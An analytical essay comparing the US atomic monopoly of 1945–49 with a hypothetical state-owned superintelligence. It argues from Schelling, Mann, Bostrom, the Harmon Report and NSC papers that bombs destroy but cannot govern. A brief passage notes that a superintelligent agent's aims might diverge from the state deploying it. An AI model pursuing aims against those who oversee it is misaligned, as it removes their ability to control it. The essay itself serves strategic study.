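# Destroying and governing: atomic weapons compared with superintelligence

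## The comparison between the atomic bomb and superintelligence

Only the United States had atomic bombs between its Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union's first test on 29 August 1949, by the dating in Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Writers on artificial intelligence often compare this monopoly with the position of whichever state first builds a superintelligence, meaning an AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, including planning, persuasion and management. No such system exists yet. The atomic monopoly is the closest recent example of a state suddenly holding a power that nobody else can match.

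*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that uses the comparison to adapt strategic concepts from the Cold War, identify mistakes to avoid, and find precedents for bold ideas about AI in radical proposals of the 1940s, such as Niels Bohr's plea to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control of atomic energy. Other people treat the American monopoly on the bomb as evidence of how a dominant power behaves. A blog post of May 2026, *The Most Powerful Thing America Ever Did Wasn't Building the Bomb*, relays Elon Musk's remark that American help in rebuilding Europe and Japan was "very unusual behavior, almost unprecedented". It then asks whether the still greater advantage that AI will bring should go to a country that conquered when it could or to the one that rebuilt. The post is popular rhetoric and proves nothing about the 1940s, but its inference is clear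 enough to examine.

### The argument in steps

The reply to that inference runs as follows.

1. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States had destructive power that no other state could match.
2. It did not use that power to dominate the world.
3. One reason is that atomic bombs destroy but do not govern. A bomb can wreck a city. It cannot patrol streets, collect taxes, run factories or make people obey.
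4. A superintelligence could do the work of governing as well as the work of destroying.
5. American restraint during the atomic monopoly is therefore weak reassurance about what a state with a superintelligence would do.

This conclusion undermines only the appeal to 1945. Someone who accepts it can still expect good conduct from the United States on other grounds, such as its courts, its elections or its allies. Leaving an unlocked safe alone is much better evidence of a man's honesty if he knew it held money than if he knew it was empty. American restraint in 1945 is closer to the case of the empty safe, because conquest by atomic bombing would have delivered ruins.

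The comparison depends mostly on what "govern" means. Governing capacity is the ability to know what happens in a territory, ensure that people there carry out orders, keep them supplied and secure their compliance. Soldiers and local officials, rather than atomic bombs, gave the United States considerable governing capacity in occupied Japan and western Germany.

### Other reasons for American restraint

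Step three gives one explanation among several. A simpler one is that the United States had too few bombs and too few ways to deliver them. Between 1945 and 1948, only a handful of specially modified B-29s, known as Silverplates, could carry an atomic weapon. Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII* puts their combat radius with one bomb aboard at about 1,500 miles, even with upgraded engines and most of the armour and gun turrets removed. To reach Moscow, crews would have had to take off from Britain or farther east.

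Readers of KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group, disagreed about whether the bombs would have been enough if they had reached their targets. One thought that the United States could have struck Soviet cities with its first few weapons and built more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a very large part of its territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that a few more ruined cities would more likely have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe. These are amateurs' conjectures, and the American war plans of the period are firmer evidence.

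Moral and political aversion is the other main candidate. Pimpale writes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war, but the idea never got past a strategy exercise. Pimpale quotes Dwight Eisenhower's objection: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Eisenhower became president only in 1953, so his objection is better evidence about the years of American superiority after the monopoly than about the monopoly itself. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* guessed that, throughout both periods, Americans would not have accepted the killing of millions in a war that nobody could present as self-defence.

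If the United States held back because it had too few bombs, then it never had the option of ruling the world, and its restraint is no better a guide to what a state with that option would do. The conclusion would hold even if step three were false. Of these explanations, aversion to mass killing is the one that supports the reassuring reading, because a country that could have conquered the world but was unwilling to kill millions to do it has shown a trait that might carry over to a new technology. But Eisenhower objected to mass death, and that objection would not apply to a means of conquest that killed hardly anyone.

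### Brute force and coercion

Step three also needs a clearer account of what bombs can and cannot obtain. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling separated brute force, which is taking something by strength, from coercion, which is making someone give it up by threatening harm. Brute force succeeds when the stronger side uses its strength against the enemy's, whereas coercion works on the enemy's wants and fears and succeeds best when the harm is held in reserve. The victim of coercion must know what the other side wants, find compliance less bad than the threatened harm, and believe that the harm will follow refusal but not compliance, since someone who expects to die either way has no reason to obey.

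Schelling wrote that "brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration." An army can expel, imprison or kill people without their help, but it needs their cooperation to get a harvest or a working railway. Schelling's example was the "come-along" holds of unarmed combat. A strong enough man can knock a suspect out, but he can get him to jail more easily by hurting him just enough that the suspect walks there himself.

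On this account, the atomic bomb was a powerful instrument of coercion, but as brute force it was of little use except for destruction. Schelling interpreted Hiroshima and Nagasaki this way, arguing that the loss of two industrial cities gained the United States little militarily and that the political target was "the survivors in Tokyo". He also wrote that it was "virtually out of the question" for Americans to conquer the Soviet Union and use its economic assets, except by threatening disaster to induce compliance. He was writing about a Soviet Union that could strike back, so this judgement does not fully apply to the late 1940s.

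His exception is a problem for step three. If a threat from the air can make a government comply, that government can do the policing and tax collecting itself, and the owner of the bomb need not govern anybody. Schelling's example of a successful threat was Denmark, which came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards because the prospect of violence made the Danes submit. Germany, however, had troops in Denmark, and a garrison can punish far more selectively than a bomber. A bomb kills the obedient along with the disobedient, so its owner cannot make punishment depend on what each person does, as coercion requires. An atomic threat might force a government to sign a treaty, but it is nearly useless against unpaid taxes, a slow shift at the shipyard or a hidden printing press, because nobody believes that a government would burn a city over such things.

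Schelling thought the bomb had changed the order of events in war. In the great wars before 1945, an army generally had to beat the opposing army before it could do decisive harm to the people behind it, so military victory was "the price of admission". Nuclear weapons let a state do monstrous harm without winning first. The state could also do this with bomber crews who then flew home, without putting soldiers in the enemy's country who could go on to run it after a victory.

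### Despotic and infrastructural power

A threat may force one large decision from a government, but ruling a country requires millions of people to comply in small ways every day. The sociologist Michael Mann's *The autonomous power of the state* (1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things that rulers can do without regularly negotiating with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who can have anyone beheaded "provided the person is at hand", so subjects out of her sight are fairly safe. A modern democracy cannot behead people on a whim, but it taxes incomes at source, stores large amounts of information about everyone and can enforce its will within the day almost anywhere it rules. Mann combines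 the two kinds of power to classify states into four types.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: contemporary capitalist democracies |
| High despotic power | Imperial: Assyria, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

A state that tried to rule the world by atomic threat alone would be an extreme case of the imperial type. It could order almost anything but would have little means of checking whether anyone obeyed. Mann credits the growth of infrastructural power to a central division of labour, literacy, coinage with standard weights and measures, and fast communication and transport, none of which is a weapon.

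He applied the same idea to armies, which in his account have two radii of control. Within the shorter radius soldiers can direct everyday behaviour, but this takes so much organised coercion and so many supplies that it works only close to the troops and along their lines of communication. Within the longer radius people pay tribute, perform acts of submission and refrain from rebelling, because refusal might bring a punitive expedition. Mann observed that military striking power has normally reached much farther than political control. His modern example was Britain's expedition to the Falkland Islands, which could defeat the Argentine regime and repeat the punishment, but could not provide the islands with a political future. The atomic bomb extended the longer radius to the range of a bomber but did not extend the shorter one.

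Mann's essay also gives reasons to doubt step four. One is that techniques of control spread. Writing began in Mesopotamia as a tool of the state's storehouses and bureaucracy, but by about the first millennium BC traders, village priests and loose federations of small states were using it to rival the empires. An AI system that helps an occupying power watch a population could likewise end up helping the population watch the occupier. Mann also suspected that despotism weakens infrastructural power. In his judgement, neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. If he was right, governing capacity depends partly on willing participation, and a conqueror with a superintelligence would have to win that participation or find a substitute for it.

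### Bostrom on the cost of taking over

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other advantages large enough to permit complete world domination. At the end of the fifth chapter, he asked whether a project with such an advantage would use it to create a singleton, his term for a world order with a single agency able to solve all major global coordination problems. He called the atomic monopoly a "vaguely analogous" case, in which the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one.

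Bostrom saw two ways the Americans could have tried to turn the monopoly into a singleton. They could have built up their arsenal and then threatened, or carried out, a first strike on the industry behind any rival nuclear programme. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who advocated a first strike or the threat of one. Or they could have traded the monopoly for a strong international government. The United States tried a version of this in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have put uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected it because he saw that the other members of the United Nations could easily outvote the Soviet Union.

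He gave several reasons why a human organisation might leave such an advantage unused. States rarely gamble everything they have for a chance of more, some acts are against their principles, and the results of an unprecedented step are hard to foresee. Conspirators also have to fear that a smaller clique will turn on them next. Finally, he judged that a negotiated settlement might have been fairly cheap, but that the moral, economic, political and human costs of attempting world conquest through nuclear war would have been "almost unthinkably large, even during the period of nuclear monopoly".

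Bostrom then imagined technology that would let one nation disarm the others without such harm. If its lead were large enough, it could disarm them all at the press of a button, with nobody killed or injured and almost no damage to infrastructure or the environment. A first strike would then be "a lot more tempting". With an even larger lead, the nation could get others to lay down their arms by persuading a great majority of their people through an extremely effective propaganda campaign about the virtues of global unity. If the campaign were meant to benefit everybody, Bostrom was not sure there would be a cogent moral objection to it.

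These hypotheticals support the argument's conclusion in a slightly different way, because they concern what it takes to gain dominance. The button removes other countries' weapons but leaves their police, tax offices, farms and opinions unchanged, so a conqueror who wanted more than disarmament would still have nearly everything to do. Mass persuasion comes closer to governing, because people who agree with an order need less watching. Bostrom called the superiority in the first case "almost magical", and neither thought experiment is evidence that the technology is possible.

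One objection to the whole argument is that domination may not require government. Pimpale redefines decisive strategic advantage as the ability and plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. A state could meet that standard by destroying laboratories and reactors without governing anyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open whether destroying a rival's nuclear and AI arsenals would be sufficient, and whether "super-persuasion" could replace attack. For a state that wants only to keep its rivals down, the bomb was a better tool than step three implies, though even that state would need to know where the laboratories were. The argument is strongest when a power wants a population's work or obedience.

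### One technology for conquest and control

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read series of essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed that superintelligence would be useful for both destroying and governing. He wrote that it would give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that authoritarians could use it "for world conquest, and to enforce total control internally".

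For the first half of the claim, he cited the Gulf War of 1991, in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let the American-led coalition destroy the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, and could even let its owner find and disable an opponent's nuclear forces. The example also fits step three, perhaps better than he intended, because the coalition had total superiority on the battlefield but went home without trying to govern Iraq.

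The second half forecasts what a dictator could do at home. Millions of robotic police would patrol the population, AI systems loyal to the ruler would assess every citizen for dissent with nearly perfect lie detection, and a machine army programmed to obey one leader would end the danger of coups and popular revolts. Such a ruler already has infrastructural power, including the tax records, the language, the officials and the identity cards. A foreign conqueror may have none of these. Step four joins Aschenbrenner's two halves by applying the domestic apparatus to a conquered country, which he did not argue for at length.

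Others doubt that the advantage would be so usable. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, but notes that it would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation, and that the leader might never get a decisive lead if AI diffused gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts Hiroshima, whose effect was instantaneous and visible to all, with electricity and the internet, which took years or decades to spread. Slow diffusion would hamper governing more than destroying, because a weapon can work from a few sites, whereas a system that administers a country has to reach every office, depot and checkpoint in it.

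The same article points to the difficulty of keeping a superintelligent agent's aims compatible with those of the state that deploys it. This difficulty has no nuclear equivalent, because a bomb has no aims. A state that governed a conquered people through a superintelligence would also have to keep control of the superintelligence.

Step four may hold better for some tasks of government than for others. Control over a conquered country has five parts. Policing is finding the people who resist and stopping them. Administration turns the ruler's orders into the daily work of officials. Production keeps the country fed and working, and determines whether the conquest is profitable. Persuasion changes what people believe and want. Legitimacy is the belief among the governed that the ruler has a right to their obedience.

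## What atomic bombing could have done to the Soviet Union, 1945–1949

To police or administer a conquered world, the United States would first have had to defeat the Soviet Union, the only state able to resist it on land. American officers and officials worked on that problem in secret during the later years of the atomic monopoly, and their papers are better evidence on step three of the argument than later conjecture. They had to estimate whether atomic bombing would make the Soviet government give in, and decide what Americans could do with the country if it did.

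### The stockpile and the bombers

For most of the period the American arsenal was tiny. The official count comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, compiled by the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, gives higher estimates for every year.

| Year | Official count | NRDC estimate | Official combined yield (kilotons of TNT) |
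|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4,190 |

The official figures deserve more weight because they rest on government records, although the department warned that it might revise them. The difference hardly matters here. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), a 1947 estimate put the number of bombs needed to defeat the Soviet Union at about 400. The official count did not pass 400 until 1951, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

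Even these small numbers overstate the arsenal of the first two years. In 1946, *American Diplomacy* reports, the United States had fewer than a dozen of the uranium and plutonium cores needed for bombs, and technical problems threatened to close part of the Hanford reactor, which made the plutonium. The armed forces also had too few trained teams to assemble the bombs they had. A witness recalled that President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned this in 1947.

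James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, also worried about whether the bombers could reach their targets. According to the official history *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Condit, 1996), he proposed a war game in September 1948 to test American bombers against industrial targets in the United States. The Air Force replied that its chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, was "absolutely certain" of dropping the bomb wherever and whenever anyone wanted. Forrestal was not satisfied, and in October he asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to evaluate both the chances of delivering the attack and its effect on the Soviet war effort. The Chiefs gave the question of delivery to Vandenberg, who was therefore judging his own service. He reported in December that the offensive could go ahead as planned. He thought, perhaps correctly, that Soviet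 anti-aircraft guns were ineffective above 25,000 feet, that Soviet all-weather fighters were negligible in number and that Soviet radar was too weak to give useful warning.

The plans also depended on airfields that the Soviet Army might take. OFFTACKLE, the emergency war plan that the Chiefs drew up in 1949 for the following two years, allotted only four bomber groups to the strategic offensive on the first day of a war. Earlier plans had used bases around Cairo and Suez, which the planners dropped because American forces could not defend the region. They expected to lose most of continental Western Europe too. By Condit's account, they thought the Allies could return only after about two years, in an invasion much like those of the Second World War, with some 41 American divisions and 63 tactical air groups.

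### The Harmon Report

Forrestal's other question, about the effects of an attack, went to a committee of six officers under Lieutenant General H. R. Harmon of the Air Force. Its report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 12 May 1949), assessed the opening phase of TROJAN, the war plan then in force. The planners assumed that the Soviet Union or one of its satellites had started a war in the fiscal year 1949. American bombers would then attack targets in 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days, striking 30 of the cities in the first fortnight while reconnaissance aircraft photographed the other 40, about which the Americans knew less. By the thirtieth day the United States would have used most of its atomic bombs. The planners wanted speed because they hoped that shock, rumour and simultaneous damage to interdependent industries would slow recovery.

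The committee had meant to work out the damage plant by plant, but it lacked up-to-date information on enough Soviet factories, so it used a cruder method for industry as a whole. It estimated the area over which each bomb would produce a blast pressure of at least five pounds per square inch above normal, enough to make buildings unusable until they were rebuilt, and compared the total with the area of the Soviet cities. Army intelligence could measure only 53 of the 70 cities because it had no suitable maps of the others, so the committee assumed 10,000 inhabitants per square mile for those. Based on Hiroshima and the density of Soviet cities, it assumed each bomb would cause 20,000 deaths and 30,000 other casualties.

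On this basis the attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. The target cities held 28 million people, about one in seven Soviet inhabitants. Dividing the casualty totals by the casualties assumed for each bomb gives about 135 bombs. The official stockpile was 50 bombs in 1948 and 170 in 1949, so the United States probably could not have carried out TROJAN in full for at least part of the year the plan covered.

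Harmon's committee expected the Soviet Union to lose 30 to 40 per cent of its industrial capacity, though not permanently. Oil refining would suffer most, and high-octane aviation fuel would soon run short. The committee put the chance of cutting raw steel capacity by 45.5 per cent at 70 per cent or better. It expected only limited damage to railways, which crews could quickly repair. It noted that Germany had maintained its war production under bombing, and had increased output of some essential materials, until the Allied attack became overwhelming in 1944. It doubted that Soviet engineers would match the Germans, but noted how fast the Soviets had rebuilt bridges and railways in the regions that Germany had occupied.

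The bombing would not stop the Soviet Army at first. Most of its weapons and ammunition were stored in border areas and satellite countries, outside the target list, so it could still advance rapidly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Lack of fuel would slow it later, but the committee could not say when because nobody in Washington knew how much fuel the Soviet armed forces had in store.

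The United States knew least about the targets that mattered most to its atomic monopoly. The planners had reserved some bombs for Soviet atomic installations, but the committee found that the United States knew too little about these sites to assign any bombs to them. It also had no evidence that the attack on the 70 cities would destroy much of the Soviet atomic programme. The United States therefore could not have achieved even Pimpale's narrower kind of domination, in which a state only stops its rivals from developing stronger technology. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb three and a half months after the committee reported.

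The most important finding for step three was political. The officers wrote that the attack "would not, per se, bring about capitulation", destroy the roots of Communism or critically weaken the leadership's power over the people. They still thought that the advantages of using the weapon early "would be transcending", because nothing else could damage Soviet industry so quickly, and they recommended every reasonable effort to deliver as many bombs as possible. But they regarded the atomic attack as preparation for other military operations, which would have to follow quickly.

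### Why the committee expected bombing to unite the population

An appendix to the report gives the reasoning. Soviet propaganda had told people for 30 years that foreign capitalists meant to destroy them, and American bombs would seem to prove it. The suspicion had a basis in history, since almost every generation since 1800 had seen a foreign army invade, and before 1917 foreigners had owned and run much of Russian industry. The bombs would also wreck factories for which Soviet citizens had gone without for decades, on the promise that prosperity would follow. Harmon and colleagues thought Russians might turn all the hatred they had felt for earlier enemies on whoever destroyed the factories.

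The officers also drew on the war that had just ended. German generals had counted largely on a political upheaval inside the Soviet Union, which never came despite enormous Soviet losses and retreats. Leningrad had held out through a long siege, and its people had kept working without utilities while thousands starved. The committee noted that some Russians had burned their own cities to deny them to an invader, but that an enemy who destroyed the cities could expect people to rally and even to accept tyranny at home rather than abuse by a foreigner.

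The Soviet secret police had informers everywhere, kept records on everyone and had crushed resistance movements by deporting whole peoples. The committee found no organised underground and did not expect one to develop. The government would seize all private radios at the outbreak of war, as it had in 1941, so the Americans would be unable to explain to the survivors why they had bombed them. The officers believed that the Allies could break this control of information only by establishing "dominating ground control". In Mann's terms, the Soviet state's infrastructural power would outlast the bombing, and the United States would have nothing to replace it with.

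The committee found mixed evidence. It reported some scepticism among Russians about anti-American propaganda, and goodwill left over from wartime aid. It thought a minority of unknown size might welcome an attack in the hope of relief from oppression, and that panic and flight from the cities might for a while be great enough to cancel every other factor. It also expected people in Poland, Czechoslovakia and the other satellites to respond with sabotage and guerrilla war against the Soviet Union. TROJAN spared those countries, which helps to explain the difference, since people may take heart at an attack on their oppressor when they have no dead of their own to mourn.

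The committee considered what would follow if the attack succeeded beyond expectation and the Soviet leadership collapsed, which it thought highly improbable. Even then, it wrote, the main immediate gain would be time. The country might fall into anarchy or break up into feudal states under whichever regional officials survived. The Communist state might re-form around an undamaged city. Some regions might cooperate in setting up governments acceptable to the Allies, but only if Allied troops took control of the ground immediately after the bombing and could carry out their aims among a resentful people, many of them starving.

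This passage helps distinguish two explanations of American restraint: the United States had too few bombs, and bombs cannot govern a country. A larger stockpile would have made the Soviet leadership more likely to collapse, but it would not have supplied the troops and administrators that the committee thought necessary afterwards. It would also have left more of the country in ruins, giving those troops and administrators more to do.

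### Weaknesses in the report

The committee assumed that every planned bomb would reach its target, because the Chiefs had assigned the question of delivery to Vandenberg. It also included a scale that reduced damage and casualties in proportion to the number of bombs that failed to arrive. In July 1949 the Chiefs told the Secretary of Defense that they would review the conclusions once they had an estimate of how many bombs would arrive. The assumption of full delivery strengthens the finding that bombing would not force a surrender, since any shortfall would have weakened the attack.

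The report may also have underestimated the effects of the bombing. The Chiefs agreed with it in general but thought that 30 to 40 per cent understated the harm to certain industries, above all petroleum, and that such sudden destruction would slow Soviet recovery considerably. They called the psychological findings probably the best estimate yet made, but told the Secretary to treat them as "informed opinions" on an obscure and controversial matter. The committee had given a similar warning about its own work. Its evidence consisted of histories, psychological studies and interviews with people who claimed to know Russia, and its appendix is full of stereotypes, such as the "child-like confidence" of the Russian masses in their leaders. What happened in Leningrad is better evidence of Soviet endurance than these findings.

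The report also covered only one month of war and left out the second phase of TROJAN, in which bombers would have kept attacking with atomic and conventional weapons. It did not cover what the Soviet government might have conceded under threat, before any bomb fell. Schelling thought coercion worked best while the harm was still only threatened.

### What to do with a defeated Soviet Union

Civilian planners took up the question of what should follow a victory. In August 1948 the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military policy, had before it a paper called NSC 20/1 that set out American aims towards the Soviet Union in peace and war. Its chapter on war begins with a part headed "The Impossibilities", and the first of these was occupying the whole country under American military administration. The paper gave four reasons:

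1. the size of the territory;
2. the number of its inhabitants;
3. the differences of language and custom between them and Americans;
4. the improbability of finding an adequate local apparatus of authority through which to work.

The first two reasons concern the number of troops. If 28 million people were a seventh of the population, the total was about 196 million, and a garrison of ten soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants would have needed nearly two million people. The United States could not have found enough soldiers even to win the war. Condit reports that the Munitions Board, the agency responsible for industrial mobilisation, checked a plan to have 80 American divisions after two years of fighting and found that it would be 4.2 million people short by then.

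The fourth reason, on which the others depend, is that the Americans would probably have lacked local officials to govern through. A conqueror with few soldiers and no knowledge of Russian can still govern if officials who know the country carry out his orders, as officials did for the Americans in occupied Japan and Germany. NSC 20/1 held out little hope of finding such officials in the Soviet Union, and an attack on the scale of TROJAN would have reduced the chance further. Harmon's committee expected the bombing to disrupt civil and military control seriously for a time and to impair it indefinitely. The harder the Americans bombed to force a surrender, the less likely they would have been to find anyone able to carry it out.

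The paper inferred that the Soviet leaders were unlikely to surrender unconditionally, since they had no reason to put themselves wholly in the power of an enemy that could not occupy their country. It pointed to the Nazis, who had kept their hold on the German population even as their territory shrank, and concluded that the United States could not count on eliminating Soviet power without an "extravagant" military effort to bring all of Russia under control. But Soviet leaders might accept a compromise peace, even a very unfavourable one.

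The paper also warned that the United States could not count on a better government taking over. Russian exile groups professed liberal principles, but nobody knew how liberal they would be in office or whether they could rule without police terror. The paper said Americans could not quickly teach democracy to a great people, and it cited Germany and Japan as proof that a foreign power cannot order a people to change its outlook, even after total defeat. The United States would still have to deal with Russian authorities whose purposes differed from its own, and the war would end in "a political settlement, politically negotiated".

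The terms proposed in the paper show what air power could still do. If a Communist regime survived, the United States was to make sure that it could not threaten its neighbours, either by taking territory from it or by "extensive destruction of important industrial and economic targets from the air". In the worst case, where Soviet power survived almost everywhere, the Americans were to demand that the regime surrender military equipment, evacuate key areas and accept terms that would make the country depend economically on the outside world. The surviving Soviet government would have had to carry out these terms itself, so Americans would not have needed to run the country.

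The National Security Council's *NSC 20/4*, whose conclusions Truman approved on 24 November 1948, turned this thinking into policy. It said that in a war the United States should pursue its aims "without a predetermined requirement for unconditional surrender". Paragraph 23 added that the government should avoid irrevocable or premature commitments on several subjects, including the "administration of government within enemy territory" and responsibility for dealing with the economic and social dislocation the war would cause. This was partly prudence, since no one could foresee how a war would end. But a government bent on world rule would have needed some idea of how to run the largest country on earth, and the United States chose to leave that question open.

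The same council thought the Soviet Union, too, would find it easier to break an opponent's defences than to control the people behind them. It believed that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months, but that the Soviet Union might well be unable to hold this territory under American air attack and against underground opposition.

### Preventive war

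By April 1950 the United States had lost its atomic monopoly but still had far more bombs than the Soviet Union. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), a review of American strategy that Truman had ordered in January, discusses whether to attack while this lead lasted. Some Americans favoured doing so, arguing that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world in every way but open fighting.

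The council rejected the idea for several reasons. American forces could take the offensive only with atomic weapons, and the council estimated that a powerful atomic blow "would not force or induce the Kremlin to capitulate". The Soviet Army could still dominate most or all of Eurasia, which would mean a long war and ruin for Western Europe. A surprise attack would also be repugnant to many Americans, and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Many people abroad would doubt that the war was just, and the United States would need their help to build an international order afterward. The council also considered a successful surprise attack after the Soviet Union had occupied Eurasia for some years, and thought that restoring a tolerable order would be so enormous a task that it was more reasonable to use other means.

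NSC 68's estimate about capitulation resembles the Harmon committee's so closely that it may derive from it, in which case the two papers are not independent evidence. NSC 68 also argued for a rapid build-up of American arms, which was a motive for making the alternatives look bad. It is still good evidence that practical and moral objections to conquest existed side by side, because moral objections alone would not explain why the council spent so much effort on what would happen after a victory.

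The council also wrote that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force the Soviet Union into acceptable agreements. This leaves open whether a government willing to make such threats would have got more from the Soviet Union.

### The case that the bomb could compel

Japan is the only country that has surrendered after atomic attack. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The U.S. Navy's Role* gives the traditional American view that only Emperor Hirohito had the moral authority to make the Japanese military give up, and that the bombs convinced him. It also notes that the first great fire raid on Tokyo, in March 1945, killed as many as 100,000 civilians, and Japan fought on for five more months. If the atomic bombs did convince Hirohito, he was responding to something other than the number of dead, perhaps the prospect of losing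 a city to every bomber that got through.

Historians who doubt this view point to the timing. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August, the Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August and invaded Manchuria early the next day, and the second bomb fell on Nagasaki later that morning. That night Hirohito sided with the ministers who wanted to accept the Allied terms if he could keep his throne. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), argued that the Soviet attack mattered more than the bombs, because Japan's leaders had been hoping that Moscow would mediate a better peace. Hirohito's statements support both sides. In his broadcast to the nation on 15 August he mentioned a new and cruel bomb, but in his message to the armed forces two days later he cited the Soviet entry into the war as a reason for surrender and did not mention the bomb. The events came too close together for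 anyone to measure how much each contributed to the surrender.

Even if the bombs alone made Japan surrender, it had already lost its navy, most of its merchant shipping and the centres of most of its large cities, and it could not strike back at the United States. It also had a working government and an emperor whose order to stop fighting the army obeyed. The Soviet Union of 1949 was unbeaten, Western Europe was within its army's reach, and Harmon's committee judged that army the most powerful in the world. Japan's surrender is therefore better evidence that atomic bombing can end a war against a beaten country than that it can win one against a great power.

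But the Japanese case does expose a weakness in step three. The United States gained control of Japan without first having the means to govern it, because the Japanese state surrendered intact and kept working. If Stalin had yielded to a threat in the same way, his officials and police could have carried out the terms, and the lack of American administrators would not have mattered much.

Some people wanted the United States to try. James Burnham, a former Trotskyist who became a leading American conservative, argued in *The Struggle for the World* (1947) that civilisation could survive only if one power controlled all atomic weapons, and that this power would be either the United States or the Soviet Union. He wanted an American-led federation of nations and admitted that a federation in which one member held the decisive weapon would really be an empire. He proposed to rely largely on alliances,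 aid and propaganda, backed by force, rather than garrison the world. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, wanted a world government with a monopoly of the bomb. In 1946 he thought it fairly certain that the Soviet Union would agree to join if the West put enough pressure on it, even at the risk of war.

Soviet conduct during the American monopoly gives this view little support. Stalin refused the Baruch Plan in 1946, and in June 1948 he blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. But the United States never told him to choose between a specific concession and the bomb, so these episodes show only that American possession of the bomb was not enough to make him yield. The bomb may still have deterred him from doing worse. The National Security Council's 1948 draft *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare* described it as the main counterweight to Soviet military power in Europe and insisted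 that Moscow must never have reason to think America would refrain from using it. A threat can prevent an invasion much more easily than it can force a state to surrender sovereignty, because a state can comply with the first demand by staying where it is.

Russell lost confidence that a threat would be enough. He still thought the war worth fighting, but in a private letter of May 1948 he wrote that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, and that if they overran Western Europe, no reconquest could undo the destruction.

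## Policing occupied territory with soldiers, informers and machines

An occupation is the control of a territory by a foreign military power that does not claim permanent sovereignty over it. If the Soviet Union had surrendered in 1949, the United States would have had to occupy the largest country on earth, and much of the work would have been standing guard. A railway bridge needs a sentry day and night. A week has 168 hours, so one post takes just over four soldiers working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for sickness, training and leave. An occupier needs such posts at depots, power stations and offices, patrols between them, and a reserve close enough to rescue any post under attack. The number of posts depends mainly on how much there is to protect, because even a few saboteurs could attack any unguarded bridge.

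Soldiers also have to know whom they are looking for. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas explained that this is hard because insurgents look like everyone else, and the people who can identify them are their neighbours. A neighbour will usually inform only if he expects to survive doing so, which depends on who controls his village at night. An army that stays can protect its informers, but if it leaves at dusk, the insurgents can kill them.

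An army that does not know who is helping the insurgents can still punish whole villages or families. Kalyvas argued that this tends to backfire, because people who suffer whether or not they help the insurgents may as well seek the insurgents' protection. He tested his theory on villages in the Argolid, in southern Greece, during the German occupation in 1943 and 1944. Killings of selected individuals were concentrated where one side was dominant but not fully in control, so that informers felt safe enough to talk and still had enemies to denounce. Such killings were rarer where the two sides were evenly matched and nobody dared to inform. One Greek region is limited evidence for a general theory, but the mechanism would apply to any conqueror who relies on residents for names. Kalyvas also found that many informers were settling private quarrels, so such a conqueror ends up punishing people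 because of those quarrels.

A secret police force can recruit informers in advance, at some expense. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and, on the usual estimate, 189,000 informers in a population of about 16 million. That is about 17 people per 1,000 inhabitants, and they did little besides watch. The informers worked part-time, but they and the Stasi's officers shared the language and habits of the people they watched.

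### How many soldiers and police

Military planners measure an occupying force by its force ratio, the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. The standard reference is the article *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) by James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Quinlivan argued that the force needed to keep order grows with the population, since its main tasks are protecting residents and cutting off the help they give insurgents. He illustrated this with cases ranging from ordinary policing to long insurgencies.

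| Case | Soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|
| Police in the United States, 1993 | 2.3 |
| US Constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 |
| United Nations force in Cambodia, early 1990s | 2.2 |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
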